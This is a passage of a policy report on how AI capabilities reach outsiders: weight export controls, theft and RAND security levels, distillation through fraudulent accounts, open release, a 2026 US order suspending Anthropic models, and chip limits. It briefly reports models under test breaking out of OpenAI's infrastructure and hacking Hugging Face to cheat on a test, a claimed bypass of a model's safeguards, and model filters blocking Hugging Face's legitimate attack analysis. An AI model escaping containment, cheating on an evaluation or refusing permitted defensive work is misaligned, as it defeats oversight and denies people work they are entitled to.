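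BIS did not specify whose training methods determined C(open), an ambiguity that might have kept the threshold lower. Closed developers had private methods for training more capable models with the same computing power, so a leading laboratory might have needed far fewer operations than an ordinary one to match the same open model.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open development outside the control. Removing the exemption would have stopped American companies from publishing their largest models, but a Chinese company could still have put its own weights on a Chinese website.

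BIS never enforced its control on the weights of advanced models, and Morrison Foerster lists it among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026. BIS can still restrict dealings with particular users or for particular purposes, but its control list no longer has an entry for these weights.

### Theft

The best-known leaks of model weights came from users the owner had chosen, or from people close to those users. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models.

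More recent cases concern secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese companies. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models. No well-known case from 2025 or 2026 involves outsiders stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only modestly reassuring, because a government that stole them would keep quiet and the owner might never find out.

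*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory and proposed five security levels. Each level should withstand a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Approximate resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
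| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable services | 1,000 people for several years, $1 billion |

RAND's levels are now more useful as a scale than as a description of current practice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including limits on outbound traffic and a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access to the weights. Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also tightened its security by mid-2025, isolating sensitive systems and blocking internet connections that staff had not approved.

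These measures fall roughly between SL3 and SL4, though neither company has published enough to place them exactly. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A laboratory therefore cannot promise on its own to keep its weights from the Chinese or Russian state if either makes stealing them a priority.

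Attackers are also improving. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability, with their safeguards off, when some of them broke out through the company's own infrastructure. They then hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test, Uren reports. The models were not trying to steal weights, but the RAND table measures attackers in people and months, and a thief using models like these would need fewer people and less time.

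### Imitation from a model's answers

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, requires only customer accounts, which a company can open under false names. In the most detailed accusation, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could exceed in a month, so an account with that volume would not have looked strange. Anthropic has an interest in the allegation because it does not sell its models in China and supports tighter chip controls, but it also has records of its own traffic that nobody else can see.

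The White House made a similar charge in July. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, said Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. The accusation came days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which one independent index ranked third among all models and another ranked second.

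It is easier to measure how much ability passes from one model to another when the same company owns both. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training a smaller open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's written reasoning. The table compares the resulting model with R1 and with a version of the same Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead.

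| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Small model trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small model trained by trial and error | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The student reached about 90% of its teacher's score, at a small fraction of the cost of training R1. This is close to the best case for an imitator, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and both tests have short answers that are easy to check. American companies now usually show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy.

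Distillation helps a company catch up on particular skills, but is less likely to explain a model that comes close to the best in the world. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 could be "explained away by distillation". His doubt is more persuasive because OpenAI would gain from action against Moonshot. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect, and he expects it to shrink as training methods change.

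Distillation also limits what hosted access can protect. An owner can close suspicious accounts, slow heavy users and hide the model's reasoning, but it cannot sell useful answers and also ensure that nobody trains another model on them.

### Open release

The easiest way for an outsider to get advanced weights is to download the ones that companies publish. The gap between those models and the best closed ones has varied, with Epoch AI estimating it at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. AISI estimated four to seven months in July 2026, but it used different tests, so the three figures do not form a reliable trend. AISI compared Chinese models from mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Kimi K3 appeared to be a significant advance on those Chinese models.

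A few months matter to a company selling models, or to a defender who must fix software before attackers get the same tools, but they are a short time for a government to write a rule, collect comments and begin enforcement.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. According to Uren, research from May 2026 showed that removing the safeguards from published weights is quick and easy. Publishing weights therefore extends the trusted group to everyone with enough hardware to run them.

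Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* recounts that American officials floated export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in response to the alleged distillation, and that the technology industry campaigned against them. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just like developers of closed ones. An essay in Just Security warns against ending open releases by American companies because universities, start-ups and most governments, which cannot afford to train a leading model, would build on Chinese ones instead.

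Beijing may close this route itself. In July 2026, it was reportedly considering export controls on new open models. Chinese companies had published their weights partly to win acceptance abroad, but their government may become less comfortable with the practice as the models get better at hacking. If it restricted new models, American companies that rely on Chinese models would become the outsiders, though they would still have every version they had already downloaded.

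### Hosted access and its foreign users in 2026

In 2026 the US government and the AI companies both used the control that comes with hosted access to decide which foreign users could use the models, but their methods were very different.

#### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order made no general exception for Five Eyes countries, although AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

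Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A bank in Sydney lost access on the same day as one in New York. The shutdown shows how completely an owner controls a hosted model, and how poorly a nationality test suits a service that people join with an email address and a payment card.

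The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the facts murky and argues that if the federal government wants to be able to switch models off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so.

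In late June the US government allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the restrictions, according to Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) attributes the change to stronger safeguards. Because the first users to regain access were American companies, allied governments had no visible priority over other foreign users.

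R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that about two weeks earlier, the president had signed an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of advanced models. A foreign customer reading that order would have had no warning that it might need a licence before the end of the month.

#### Whether an answer is an export

Export law had not previously treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds Commerce's position weak. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies to the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

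Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because a user can extract the model's abilities from its answers through distillation. The essay's counterargument is an analogy with ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version customers run, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make access to software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

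Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that certain answers might be exports even if access to the model is not, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. That theory would support a ban on particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

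A control on the weights themselves would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary users. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the flaw. A customer of the model sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the restrictions about a week later. Unless Congress changes the law, any future attempt to reserve hosted models for trusted countries will depend on the answer to the same legal question.

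#### How the companies choose

Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give leading security firms and researchers access to models with advanced hacking skills so that they can find flaws in widely used software before attackers do. The companies choose these users for their work and reputation, whereas a government would normally consider their country first.

For its ordinary services, Anthropic also applies an ownership test: since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not offer its products, such as China. This resembles BIS's headquarters test, but no law required Anthropic to adopt it, and Anthropic can change it without consulting anyone. The test also depends on customers telling the truth, and the alleged 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggest that a determined company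 can get past it.

Hosted access can also fail honest users. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This let Hugging Face work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without its sensitive data leaving its own systems.

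A list of vetted defenders who get looser filters would help with this, and Glasswing and Daybreak come close to being one. But Hugging Face needed help during an emergency and had no time to apply. A company in Jakarta or São Paulo would find it even harder to prove to an American laboratory that it is a legitimate defender, whereas it could use the Chinese model without applying.

### Whether chip limits still matter

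If outsiders can copy, imitate or download a model nearly as good as the best, the United States may seem to gain little by restricting chips. A July 2026 Lawfare article rejects the idea that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. The opposing view is that weights are useless without machines to run them, and that a company needs many more machines to produce the next model.

Running one copy takes few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold a terabyte of weights with some room to spare. A Chinese company can rent 12 million TPP abroad without a licence, which is equivalent to 758 H100s and enough to run 47 such copies at once.

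Each copy can serve many users. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that an eight-chip H800 server produced about 14,800 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At that rate, 94 servers, the most that fit under the limit, would produce about 1.4 million tokens a second, enough for almost 28,000 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. The real number would be lower because DeepSeek's model has fewer than a trillion parameters and agents also have to read, but it would still be more than enough for a serious hacking campaign.

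BIS said its November rule would limit computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them. But these figures suggest that chip limits do little to stop a small group from misusing weights it already has. They have more effect on a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy. DeepSeek ran its whole public service on an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day in February 2025. Suppose 100 million people each use 100,000 tokens a day, which is plausible if agents do much of their office work. At DeepSeek's rate, those 10 trillion tokens a day would take about 63,000 chips running continuously.

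Improving a model also takes many chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, and much less to the final training of the models it released. Someone who steals a model's weights benefits from those experiments but still needs chips to run new ones. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In December 2025, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because the company had trained it with less computing power.

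Even distillation takes chips, because the imitator has to train on millions of answers and then test the result. But stolen or copied abilities can replace some of this work, so a company with those abilities can do more with the same number of chips. Chip limits are therefore less effective, but not pointless.

Limiting a Chinese company's supply of chips does little to stop the spread of a model whose weights it has published, because foreign customers run the model on their own chips. When Saudi Aramco runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines, for example, restricting DeepSeek's chips does not reduce that use. The limits can still slow the development of the next Chinese model.
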